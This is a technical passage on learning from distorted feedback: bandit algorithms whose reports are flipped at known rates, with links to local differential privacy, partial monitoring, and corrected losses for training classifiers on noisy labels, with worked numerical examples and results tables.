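*UCB-CF* uses the simpler interval $\hat\lambda_a \pm \sqrt{f(t)/(2N_a)}$, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds the service has shown film A 2,000 times, with reports averaging 0.58, and film B 8,000 times, with reports averaging 0.74. The upper limits are about 0.643 for A and 0.772 for B. For B, $g_B(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x$, so the score is $(0.772-0.1)/0.8 \approx 0.84$. A's mean report can't exceed $g_A(1) = 0.6$, so its upper limit is outside the possible range and its score is 1. The service shows A next, even though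 A's reports have a lower average. Converting an interval to rewards divides its width by the slope of $g_a$, which makes A's interval five times as wide and B's 1.25 times as wide. The learner therefore tests an option for longer when its reports carry less information.

*TS-CF* is a version of *Thompson sampling*, in which the learner plays each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. The learner starts with a uniform prior on each $\lambda_a$. After $s$ positive and $r$ negative reports from option $a$, the posterior for $\lambda_a$ is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $r+1$. In each round, the learner draws $\theta_a$ from each posterior and plays the option with the highest $g_a^{-1}(\theta_a)$.

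The regret of kl-UCB-CF is at most

$$\sum_{a\neq 1} \frac{\Delta_a \log T}{d(\lambda_a,\, g_a(\mu_1))} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\log T}\right),$$

so it matches the lower bound, including the constant. The argument is much like the one for ordinary upper confidence bounds. Suppose that the best option's mean feedback lies inside its interval and the learner nonetheless picks an inferior option $a$, with $g_a$ increasing. The score of $a$ is then at least that of option 1, which is at least $\mu_1$. So $g_a^{-1}(u_a) \ge \mu_1$, or $u_a \ge g_a(\mu_1)$. The interval around $\hat\lambda_a$ can reach that far only while $N_a$ is below about $\log T/d(\lambda_a, g_a(\mu_1))$. The rounds in which option 1's mean feedback lies outside its interval add only a term of order $\log\log T$.

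TS-CF also matches the lower bound. For every $\psi > 0$, its regret is at most $1+\psi$ times the same sum, plus a constant that depends on $\psi$ and on the problem. UCB-CF has regret of order $\sum_a \Delta_a \log T/(\lambda_a - g_a(\mu_1))^2$, which follows from *Pinsker's inequality*, $d(x,y) \ge 2(x-y)^2$. This guarantee grows with $T$ at the same rate as the lower bound but has a larger constant, especially when the mean feedback is near 0 or 1, where $d$ is much larger than $2(x-y)^2$.

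### The ten-option experiment

In their main simulation, Gajane and colleagues used ten options. The best had film A's mean reward (0.9) and flip rate (40%), and the other nine had film B's (0.8 and 10%), so the mean feedback was again 0.58 for the best option and 0.74 for each of the others. They ran each algorithm for up to 100,000 rounds and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

By the usual formula, an ordinary kl-UCB learner that treats the reports as rewards plays the best option about $\log(100{,}000)/d(0.58, 0.74) \approx 190$ times and then almost never again, so it loses close to 10,000 in total.

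For a learner that knows the flip rates, the lower bound gives an idea of what is achievable. If one of the inferior options were as good as the best, its reports would average $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so the relevant divergence is

$$d(0.74, 0.82) = 0.74\log\frac{0.74}{0.82} + 0.26\log\frac{0.26}{0.18} \approx 0.0196 .$$

Each inferior option then needs about $11.51/0.0196 \approx 586$ plays, and the nine together add $9 \times 0.1 \times 586 \approx 527$ to the regret. With honest answers the divergence is $d(0.8, 0.9) \approx 0.0444$ and the regret is about 233, so the flipping a little more than doubles the unavoidable regret. These figures are only indicative, because the bound holds in the limit of large $T$, and 100,000 rounds may be too few for the leading term to dominate. With all its smaller terms included, Gajane and colleagues' guarantee for kl-UCB-CF comes to more than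 3,000 for this problem.

Regret depends heavily on which options have noisy reports. If reports on the nine inferior options were accurate with probability 0.6, the learner would have to distinguish a mean report of 0.56 from one of 0.58. The same formula then gives a regret of about 12,700, whatever the flip rate of the best option. A learner can't lose more than 10,000 in 100,000 rounds, so the formula doesn't apply yet at this horizon, and the learner would still be far from settling on the best option.

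The simulation also included a baseline, Wrapper, that inverts each report separately and passes the results to a standard bandit algorithm. For the best option, the inverse of $0.4 + 0.2x$ turns a report of 1 into 3 and a report of 0 into −2. These values average to the option's true mean reward, since $3 \times 0.58 - 2 \times 0.42 = 0.9$. But the standard algorithm is designed for rewards between 0 and 1, and these span a range five times as wide. Its confidence intervals are therefore much too narrow, and it can stop choosing the best option if that option's early reports are unusually low. Gajane and colleagues found that Wrapper did worse than kl-UCB-CF and TS-CF, and they also attribute this to its neglect of the variance. The advantage of their algorithms over the competitors grew with the number of rounds. So even where $g_a$ is a straight line, and inverting before averaging causes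 no bias, a learner still has to allow for the extra noise.

In Gajane and colleagues' conference talk, the nine inferior options had a mean reward of 0.6 instead. With the flip rates of the main simulation, their mean feedback is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.58$, the same as the best option's. An ordinary learner therefore cannot tell the ten options apart, so on average it spends a tenth of its rounds on each and loses about 27,000 in reward over 100,000 rounds. For a learner that knows the flip rates, the lower-bound term is only about 200, because an inferior option's mean feedback of 0.58 is far from the 0.82 it would have if its mean reward matched the best option's.

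### Which distortions the learner needs to know

If all the options share one increasing $g$, then $g_a(\mu_1) = g(\mu_1) = \lambda_1$, and the lower bound becomes

$$\sum_{a\ne1} \frac{\Delta_a}{d(\lambda_a, \lambda_1)} .$$

An ordinary kl-UCB learner, which does not use $g$, reaches this bound because it plays each inferior option about $\log T/d(\lambda_a,\lambda_1)$ times. It makes the same choices as kl-UCB-CF, apart from ties at the end of the scale, because $g^{-1}(u_a)$ is highest for the option with the highest $u_a$. Knowing $g$ would let the learner work out how many viewers like the best film, but would not help it find that film. If the shared $g$ is decreasing, the learner needs to know only that it is decreasing. These results require $g$ to relate average reward to average feedback, as it does in this model.

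When each option has its own distortion, $g_a(\mu_1)$ is generally not the mean feedback of any option, so the learner can't estimate it without knowing $g_a$. In the experiment where all reports average 0.58, option 7 would be the best if it had the higher flip rate instead of option 1. The reports would have the same distribution in both cases, so a learner that didn't know the flip rates could only guess which option was best.

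### Randomised response and the price of privacy

Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to get truthful answers to embarrassing survey questions, since nobody can tell from a single answer what is true of the person who gave it. In the notation of Gajane and colleagues, $p_{00} = 1-\rho_0$ is the chance that a true 0 stays a 0, and $p_{11} = 1-\rho_1$ is the chance that a true 1 stays a 1. The slope of $g$ is $p_{00}+p_{11}-1$. When the slope is zero, the reports contain no information about the rewards.

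The usual way to state how much privacy this provides is *local differential privacy*. A random mechanism $M$ is $\varepsilon$-locally private if

$$P(M(x) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(x') \in S)$$

for all possible true values $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of reports. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees a report can then change their odds on the true answer by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For film A this factor is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and for film B it is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The privacy is "local" because the randomisation happens on the user's side. In *global* differential privacy, users trust the service with their real answers, and the service adds noise so that outsiders can't infer them from its recommendations.

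For a given $\varepsilon$, the best choice is the steepest $g$ that the definition allows. This means $p_{00} = p_{11} = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, with slope $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. Combining the regret bound for kl-UCB-CF with Pinsker's inequality gives a leading term of

$$\sum_{a\ne1} \frac{\log T}{2\Delta_a} \left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^{2} .$$

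Gajane and colleagues state the bound with a 2 in the numerator instead of the denominator, which is correct but four times looser than necessary. Privacy multiplies the bound by the squared factor, which is about $4/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Chance of an honest report | Slope | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 17 |
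| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.1 |

Gajane and colleagues also tested their ten options at values of $\varepsilon$ from 1/8 to 8. Regret fell as $\varepsilon$ rose, but it hardly changed below 1/4 or above 4. Above 4, it levels off because the factor in the table is already close to 1. Below 1/4, it is limited by the maximum possible loss. At $\varepsilon = 1/4$ the lower-bound term is about 33,000, more than three times the most a learner can lose in 100,000 rounds.

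*Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for yes-or-no data in which both answers are equally sensitive, randomised response is optimal under every measure of usefulness that further processing of the reports can't increase. Privacy requires less distortion if only one of the answers is sensitive. In Mangat's variant, applied to a survey about drug use, everyone who has used drugs answers truthfully, and people who never have sometimes answer "yes" to protect those who have. This allows a slope of $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor drops from 4.7 to 2.5, but a "no" now reveals that the person has never used drugs.

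Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Local Differential Privacy*, were the first to prove a regret lower bound for every $\varepsilon$-private learner that has the same order as the upper bounds when $\varepsilon \le 1$. Their bound is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log T} \ge \frac{1}{(e^{\varepsilon}-e^{-\varepsilon})^2}\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_a} .$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the coefficient of $1/\Delta_a$ is 0.18, about thirteen times smaller than the 2.34 in the upper bound for kl-UCB-CF. A newer inequality removes most of this difference. Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, uses the fact that every $\varepsilon$-private mechanism shrinks the divergence between two data distributions to at most $\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^2$ of its original size. In the proof of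 the lower bound above, each play of option $a$ then yields at most that fraction of $d(\mu_a, \mu_1+\eta)$, and the result is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log T} \ge \left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^{2}\sum_{a\ne1}\frac{\Delta_a}{d(\mu_a,\mu_1)} .$$

Every private mechanism therefore multiplies the regret without privacy by at least the squared factor. When mean rewards are near one half, where $d(\mu_a,\mu_1) \approx 2\Delta_a^2$, randomised response with kl-UCB-CF increases regret by almost exactly that factor. Elsewhere the increase can be larger. In the ten-option experiment, the inferior options have a slope of 0.8 and a factor of 1.56, but the lower-bound term rose from 233 to 527, a factor of 2.26. Before flipping, rewards from options with means of 0.8 and 0.9 vary little, so the flips add proportionally more noise than they would near one half.

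### Private rewards that are not yes-or-no

Ren and colleagues extend randomised response to a reward $r$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The user's device sends a 1 with probability $(re^{\varepsilon} + 1 - r)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and a 0 otherwise. The mean feedback is a straight-line function of the mean reward, with the same slope as before, so the learner can still average first and then invert, whatever the distribution of the rewards. Ren and colleagues also analyse a device that adds Laplace noise with variance $2/\varepsilon^2$ to each reward. This leaves the mean unchanged, so the learner doesn't need to invert it, but the noise still increases the regret bound. The factor due to privacy in the bound is $(1+4/\varepsilon)^2$, which is 25 at $\varepsilon = 1$, against 4.7 for the yes-or-no reports. They note that a sharper analysis of Laplace noise might narrow the difference, although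 the yes-or-no reports also did better in their simulations.

In one version of Ren and colleagues' method, if rewards have no upper or lower limit, the device first passes them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped increasing function. They assume that the noise around the mean has the same distribution for every option. An option with a higher mean then stochastically dominates one with a lower mean, so the sigmoid can't reverse the order of the means.

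When there are more than two possible answers, as with star ratings, the best mechanism depends on $\varepsilon$ and belongs to a family called *staircase mechanisms*. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) finds that randomised response is optimal when $\varepsilon$ is large, and that a mechanism with only two possible reports is optimal when $\varepsilon$ is small. When privacy is strong (small $\varepsilon$), randomised response can transmit as little as 35% of the information that the best mechanism would.

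Global privacy can add much less regret than local privacy. Tossou and Dimitrakakis designed an algorithm with regret of order $\log T + 1/\varepsilon$, so the regret added by global privacy doesn't grow with $T$. *DP-NCB* (2025) describes later work in which global privacy adds no regret in the long run if $\varepsilon$ is much larger than the gaps. These results depend on the exact definition of privacy, though. *Differential Privacy for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) derives lower bounds on regret that grow by a multiplicative factor under both local and non-local privacy, and the local bound is higher. Under local privacy the increase has to multiply $\log T$, because every reading carries less information.

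### Private contexts, changing tastes and adversaries

Gajane (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits*, listed distortion in contextual problems as future work. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner can base its choice on something about the user, such as an age group, and the best film may differ between groups. Richard considers the case where the group is private too. The service sends the user a rule that assigns a film to every group, the user's device applies it, and a randomised message comes back. With $S$ groups, $K$ films, $T$ users and $\varepsilon \le 1$, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

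$$\frac{S\sqrt{KT}}{\varepsilon},$$

up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log K}$, compared with $\sqrt{SKT}$ without privacy. If users revealed their group and hid only their opinion, it would be $\sqrt{SKT}/\varepsilon$. Hiding the group therefore costs an extra factor of $\sqrt S$, or 10 for a hundred groups, because the service no longer knows which group a report is about.

In Richard's method, the user's device hides both at once. It prepares a list of $S$ zeros and puts a 1 in the user's position if the user liked the film. It then randomises each entry separately: a 1 stays a 1 with probability one half, and a 0 becomes a 1 with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. The service knows these probabilities, so it can correct for them when estimating the reward for each group and film. It feeds the estimates to *EXP3*, an algorithm that raises the weight of each option exponentially with its estimated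 reward. The groups can arrive in any order, whereas earlier methods with regret of order $\sqrt T$ required random arrivals.

In full *reinforcement learning*, each user goes through $H$ steps and every choice affects the next situation. For small $\varepsilon$, Richard proves a lower bound of order $HS\sqrt{KT}/\varepsilon$ and an upper bound of order $H^2S^2\sqrt{KT}/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, where $S$ is now the number of situations. Closing the gap of a factor of $HS$ between these bounds is an open problem.

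Tastes may also change over time. Gajane (2023), in *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment*, divides the $T$ rounds into $L$ stretches. Mean rewards are fixed within each stretch and change abruptly between stretches, at unknown times. An algorithm designed for fixed rewards can then have regret that grows in proportion to $T$. Gajane therefore runs kl-UCB-CF on only the most recent $w = \sqrt{4eT/(L+4)}$ rounds, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{LT}$ for each option, up to logarithms and a term with the squared slope in its denominator. The distortions may change too, as long as the learner always knows the current ones. The guarantee is of limited use when reports are very noisy. With 100,000 rounds and four stretches, the window is about 370 rounds. Even if the service used all of them for film A, its estimate would have a standard error of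 about 0.13, which is larger than the gap of 0.1 between the two films.

An adversary may instead choose the rewards, without following any fixed distribution. *Differential Privacy for Multi-armed Bandits* cites a private version of EXP3, also by Tossou and Dimitrakakis, with regret of order $\sqrt T\log T/\varepsilon$ in this setting.

### Partial monitoring, where feedback need not be invertible

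All these methods need a $g_a$ that the learner can invert, but the more general theory of *partial monitoring* does not. In each round the learner chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome, which together determine a loss and a signal. The learner knows how both are determined but sees only the signal, which may reveal little or nothing about the loss of the action it just took. To do well, it only needs to find out which action is better, and it can combine signals from different actions to do this.

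Gajane and colleagues summarise the main result, in which Bartók and others sort these games into four classes by the best possible worst-case regret. In a *trivial* game the regret is zero, because one action is at least as good as the others whatever happens. In an *easy* game it is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, as in an ordinary bandit. In a *hard* game it is of order $T^{2/3}$, and in a *hopeless* game it grows in proportion to $T$.

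A variation on the film service shows where the $T^{2/3}$ comes from. Suppose that reports on film A are pure coin tosses, so $g_A$ is flat, but the service can get a viewer's honest opinion through an interview that adds a fixed amount to the regret. After $n$ interviews it knows the share of satisfied viewers to within about $1/\sqrt n$. If the two films' shares differ by about that much, it may choose the wrong film and lose up to $T/\sqrt n$ over the remaining rounds. The total, $n + T/\sqrt n$, is smallest when $n$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, which makes the regret of order $T^{2/3}$ too. Unlike a test in an ordinary bandit, each interview adds the same amount to the regret however close the films are. If the service can't interview anyone, the game is hopeless, because nothing it observes depends on how good film A is.

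Gajane and colleagues point out that corrupt bandits don't fit directly into this framework because they need additional constraints on the environment. In a standard partial-monitoring game the outcome determines the signal, so the outcome would have to include whether the user's device flips the answer. An unrestricted environment could then produce any pattern of flips, but the film service relies on flips occurring at the announced rate. The four classes also describe only the worst case over all problems of a given kind, so they don't capture the $\log T$ regret that kl-UCB-CF achieves when the gaps are fixed.

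## Labels with known error rates

A bandit learner only compares options with one another, so it can ignore an increasing distortion that all the options share. A classifier instead compares each item's estimated probability with a fixed cut-off, for instance to decide whether an email is spam. A distortion changes these probabilities, so the usual cut-off may no longer be right.

Let $x$ be the features of an item, $y$ its true label (1 or 0), and $\eta(x)$ the probability that $y = 1$ given those features. The learner trains on labels $\tilde y$ that are sometimes wrong. Under *class-conditional label noise*, the false positive rate $\rho_0$ and the false negative rate $\rho_1$ don't depend on the item's features. An item can show a positive label because it is positive and the label survived, or because it is negative and the label flipped. The probability of a positive label is therefore

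$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta(x) + \rho_0\,(1-\eta(x)) = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\eta(x) + \rho_0 .$$

This is the same straight line as for the films, applied to each item's probability. It rises if $\rho_0+\rho_1 < 1$. If the sum is above 1, the learner can swap the two labels, which brings the sum below 1. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) builds two training methods on this relation for learners who know both rates.

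### How far the cut-off moves

A learner that wants to make as few mistakes as possible should call an item positive when $\eta(x) > \tfrac12$. On the scale of the noisy labels, that cut-off becomes

$$\tilde\eta(x) > \frac{1-\rho_1+\rho_0}{2}.$$

Suppose $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.3$. Then $\tilde\eta = 0.1 + 0.6\,\eta$ and the correct cut-off is 0.4. An item with $\eta = 0.55$ is more likely positive than not, but it has a positive label only 43% of the time. A classifier that treats the labels as correct and keeps the cut-off at 0.5 calls it negative. It makes the same mistake on every item with $\eta$ between 0.5 and 0.667. At the top of that range it is wrong two times out of three, while calling the item positive would be wrong one time in three.

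If $\rho_1$ is above one half, even an item that is certainly positive is labelled positive less than half the time, so the naive classifier may never predict "positive". This can easily happen in *positive-unlabelled learning*, where the learner has some confirmed positives and treats everything else as negative. Here $\rho_0 = 0$, and $\rho_1$ is the share of positives that nobody has confirmed.

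With symmetric noise, $\rho_0 = \rho_1 = \sigma$, the relation becomes

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\sigma)\left(\eta(x)-\tfrac12\right),$$

so for $\sigma < \tfrac12$ the cut-off stays at one half and the learner doesn't need to know $\sigma$. Natarajan and colleagues trained an ordinary support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on a two-dimensional benchmark called "banana". It was right on 90.8% of test items after training on clean labels, 90.6% with a fifth of the labels flipped, and 88.5% with two fifths flipped.

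This argument concerns the best of all possible classifiers, but a learner often chooses from a smaller set. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, cite a known result that with simple models, typically linear ones, even mild symmetric noise can leave the learner with a classifier hardly better than guessing. The usual training losses assign a very large loss to a flipped label on an item far from the boundary, and a linear classifier may have to tilt its whole boundary to reduce that loss.

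### Why rankings and the balanced error survive

Because $\tilde\eta$ is an increasing function of $\eta$, both rank items in the same order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the theory to gamma-ray data, notes that a learner can therefore get an optimal scoring function directly from the noisy labels, and that the only difficulty is choosing the cut-off.

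A common measure of ranking quality is the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Let $\alpha$ be the share of positive labels that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of negative labels that are wrong. Draw one item with a positive label and one with a negative label. With probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ both labels are right, and the first item scores higher with probability AUC. With probability $\alpha\beta$ both are wrong, and that chance is $1-\text{AUC}$. Otherwise the two items belong to the same true class, and the chance is one half. Adding these up gives

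$$\text{AUC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

If half of all items are positive, the error rates above give $\alpha = 0.125$ and $\beta = 0.25$. A scoring function with a true AUC of 0.9 then has an AUC of 0.75 on the noisy labels, and one with a true AUC of 0.8 has about 0.69. Both noisy values are too low, but the better function still scores higher.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this formula and shows that it also holds for the *balanced error*, the average of a classifier's error rates on truly positive and truly negative cases. The cut-off on $\eta$ that minimises the balanced error is the share of true positives, $\pi$. The straight line that takes $\eta$ to $\tilde\eta$ also takes $\pi$ to the share of positive labels, which the learner can count. The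 learner can therefore use that share as its cut-off on $\tilde\eta$ and minimise the balanced error without knowing either of the labels' error rates. In the example, 40% of the labels are positive, and 0.4 is the correct cut-off.

This works for the number of mistakes only because half the items were positive. If 10% were positive, minimizing the balanced error would require a cut-off of $\eta = 0.1$. That suits someone who considers a missed positive nine times as bad as a false alarm, but it produces many more mistakes than a cut-off of one half. Menon and colleagues also prove that when $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\pi$ can take any values independently, the balanced error is the only measure of its kind for which the noisy labels alone determine the cut-off.

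### An unbiased loss from two equations

Training usually means minimising an average *loss*. Write $\ell(t,y)$ for the loss from predicting $t$ when the true label is $y$. Natarajan and colleagues look for a replacement $\tilde\ell(t,\tilde y)$ which the learner can compute from the noisy label and which equals the true loss on average over the flips. That gives one condition for each true label:

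$$(1-\rho_1)\,\tilde\ell(t,1) + \rho_1\,\tilde\ell(t,0) = \ell(t,1),$$
$$\rho_0\,\tilde\ell(t,1) + (1-\rho_0)\,\tilde\ell(t,0) = \ell(t,0).$$

Multiply the first equation by $1-\rho_0$ and the second by $\rho_1$, and subtract. The terms in $\tilde\ell(t,0)$ cancel and leave

$$\tilde\ell(t,1) = \frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell(t,1) - \rho_1\,\ell(t,0)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}, \qquad
\tilde\ell(t,0) = \frac{(1-\rho_1)\,\ell(t,0) - \rho_0\,\ell(t,1)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},$$

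where the second formula follows in the same way.

With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and rates of 0.1 and 0.3, predicting "positive" now has a loss of −0.5 if the label is positive and 1.17 if it is negative. Predicting "negative" has losses of 1.5 and −0.17. The item with $\eta = 0.55$ has a positive label 43% of the time, so the average loss is $0.43 \times (-0.5) + 0.57 \times 1.17 = 0.45$ for "positive" and 0.55 for "negative". These are the true error probabilities, so the learner correctly chooses "positive" without moving any cut-off.

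Unlike the shifted cut-off, the corrected loss also works when the learner can choose only from a restricted set of classifiers, because the average corrected loss converges to the true expected loss for every classifier in the set. Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ labels, the learner's expected loss exceeds the lowest in the set by at most

$$4\,L_\rho\,\mathfrak{R} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad L_\rho = \frac{1+|\rho_1-\rho_0|}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}\,L .$$

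Here $L$ is the steepest slope of the original loss, and $\mathfrak R$, the *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well the classifiers in the set can fit random labels. For linear classifiers of bounded size, $\mathfrak R$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, $L_\rho$ is $2L$, so it takes four times as many labels to make the first term as small as it would be with clean data. With both rates at 0.4, it takes 25 times as many.

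A small data set can't supply that many. On a heart-disease benchmark with 270 records, Natarajan and colleagues' corrected logistic regression was right on 83% of test items when both rates were 0.2 and on only 57% when both were 0.4. (They chose the rates used in the correction by cross-validation instead of giving the learner the true ones, which may account for part of the drop.)

Subtracting one loss from another can also destroy *convexity*, the bowl shape that lets standard methods find the minimum reliably. The corrected loss stays convex if the second derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $t$ is the same for both labels. The logistic loss meets this condition because it equals $\log(1+e^t) - t$ for a positive label and $\log(1+e^t)$ for a negative one, and these differ only by $t$, whose second derivative is zero. The corrected version is ordinary logistic regression with the label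 1 replaced by $(1-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$ and the label 0 by $-\rho_0/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$. At rates of 0.1 and 0.3 these are 1.5 and −0.17. The same inversion of single reports turned film A's "liked" into 3 and "not liked" into −2.

In Natarajan and colleagues' second method, the learner instead multiplies its losses on positive labels by $1-\alpha^*$ and those on negative labels by $\alpha^*$, where $\alpha^* = (1-\rho_1+\rho_0)/2$. In the example the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Negative labels count for less because positives are mislabelled more often than negatives. The weighted error on noisy labels equals $(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)/2$ times the true error rate plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both. Practitioners had already used weighted support vector machines and weighted logistic regression on such data, and this result explains why they work. The weighted loss is also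 convex whenever the original loss is, including for the *hinge loss* of support vector machines, where the unbiased correction is not convex.

### Any noise that a linear map can undo

With more than two classes, a *transition matrix* $T$ takes the place of the two error rates. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an item of class $i$ arrives with label $j$. In the two-class case,

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho_0 & \rho_0 \\ \rho_1 & 1-\rho_1 \end{pmatrix},$$

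and its determinant is $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. Write the losses of a prediction under each possible label as a list $\ell$. Patrini and colleagues' *backward correction* replaces this list with $T^{-1}\ell$. For an item of class $i$, the expected corrected loss is the $i$-th entry of $T\,T^{-1}\ell = \ell$, the true loss, just as in the two-equation version.

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, extend this to cases where the learner sees something other than a label. They call a noise process *reconstructible* if some linear map turns the distribution of the observed data back into that of the true data. The same map then yields a corrected loss with the right expectation. For example, suppose an annotator gives a set of candidate classes that always contains the true one and includes each wrong class with probability $\sigma$. If class $j$ has true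 share $p_j$, it appears in a share $\sigma + (1-\sigma)p_j$ of the sets. If $\sigma = 0.2$ and 60% of the sets include "cat", half of the items are cats. Labels that go missing at known rates are another example.

They also bound how well the learner does. If it picks from a finite number $M$ of classifiers by minimising the corrected loss $\ell_R$, its expected excess loss is at most

$$\|\ell_R\|_\infty \sqrt{\frac{2\log M}{n}},$$

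where $\|\ell_R\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value that the corrected loss can take. Reconstructible noise therefore leaves the rate $1/\sqrt n$ intact and changes only the constant, which grows with the entries of the inverse. Some problems allow a faster rate of $1/n$ on clean data, for example when one of the available classifiers makes no mistakes at all. With two classes, van Rooyen and Williamson show that this rate survives label noise too, with a constant that grows by $\left(\frac{1+|\rho_0-\rho_1|}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}\right)^2$.

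Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a limit on how much a better method could reduce the larger constant when the noise is symmetric. If no method can guarantee an error below $C/\sqrt n$ with clean labels, none can guarantee one below $C/\sqrt{(1-2\sigma)\,n}$ with noisy ones. This lower bound multiplies the number of labels needed by $1/(1-2\sigma)$, whereas Natarajan and colleagues' upper bound multiplies it by $1/(1-2\sigma)^2$. Van Rooyen and Williamson find a similar gap between their own upper and lower bounds and don't know which is loose. For symmetric flips, the inequality that Richard used for private bandits suggests that the lower bound is the loose one. Flipping labels at rate $\sigma$ shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence to at most $(1-2\sigma)^2$ of its original size, so any clean-label lower bound based on this divergence becomes one that requires $1/(1-2\sigma)^2$ times as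 many noisy labels.

| Share of labels flipped | Extra labels by van Rooyen and Williamson's lower bound | Extra labels by the divergence argument |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.25 | × 1.6 |
| 20% | × 1.7 | × 2.8 |
| 30% | × 2.5 | × 6.3 |
| 40% | × 5 | × 25 |
| 45% | × 10 | × 100 |

Van Rooyen and Williamson suggest using such bounds to decide which data to buy, starting with the source that has the lowest product of price and $\|\ell_R\|_\infty^2$. By the last column of the table, labels with 20% errors are a better purchase than clean labels if they cost less than about 36% as much, and labels with 40% errors only if they cost less than 4% as much.

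### Forward correction

The inverse of $T$ can have large entries even when most labels are right. Suppose annotators always recognise aeroplanes but can hardly tell cats from dogs, labelling each correctly 52% of the time. If the three classes are equally common, 68% of all labels are correct. But the cat and dog rows of $T$, (0.52, 0.48, 0) and (0.48, 0.52, 0), are almost the same, so the inverse has entries of 13 and −12. Every "cat" or "dog" label then enters the training loss with weights of that size, which makes the estimate vary widely. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing $T$ with the identity matrix before inverting it. This makes the weights smaller but biases the loss.

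A negative loss causes a further problem in large neural networks. With the corrected logistic loss above, an item labelled positive has a loss of $\log(1+e^t) - 1.5\,t$, which is about $-0.5\,t$ for large $t$ and has no lower limit. A network that can memorise individual labels can therefore reduce its training loss without limit by raising $t$ on those items, without learning anything about the true classes.

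*Forward correction* avoids the inverse. The network outputs a vector $\hat p$ of probabilities for the true classes. The learner multiplies it by the transpose of $T$ to get the probabilities that the network implies for the noisy labels, and compares those with the labels it actually has. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an item with label $j$ has the loss

$$-\log \sum_i T_{ij}\,\hat p_i .$$

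The average loss is smallest when the implied label probabilities $T^\top \hat p$ equal the real ones, $T^\top p$. If $T$ is invertible, that happens only when $\hat p = p$. The same holds for every *proper* loss, meaning one that the true probabilities minimise on average.

Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction. Its loss on noisy labels has the same best predictor as the ordinary loss on clean labels, but the two losses differ in how much worse other predictors score. A network that can't represent the true probabilities may therefore learn a different approximation than it would from clean labels. In exchange, the corrected loss is bounded. When 10% of negatives and 30% of positives are mislabeled, the loss on a positive label is between 0.36 and 2.30.

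A network can still memorise labels under forward correction. If the two classes are equally common and the features determine the true class, a perfect classifier has an average forward loss of 0.47 at these rates, because it can't predict the flips. A network that memorises every label reaches 0.21. *Label Noise* (2023) uses the perfect classifier's loss as a lower limit during training, since a training loss below it is a sign of overfitting.

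Patrini and colleagues compared the two corrections in 2016 on images whose labels they had corrupted themselves. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they relabeled 2s as 7s, 3s as 8s and 7s as 1s, and swapped the labels of 5s and 6s, each with probability 0.6. In CIFAR-10 they corrupted the labels of pairs such as cats and dogs in much the same way, and in CIFAR-100 they changed labels to the next class within groups of five similar classes. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly when the learner was given $T$.

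| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (32 layers) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no correction | 97.9 | 90.1 | 68.5 |
| Corrupted labels, no correction | 53.0 | 53.6 | 17.1 |
| Corrupted labels, backward | 93.0 | 74.3 | 36.8 |
| Corrupted labels, forward | 97.3 | 87.6 | 68.4 |

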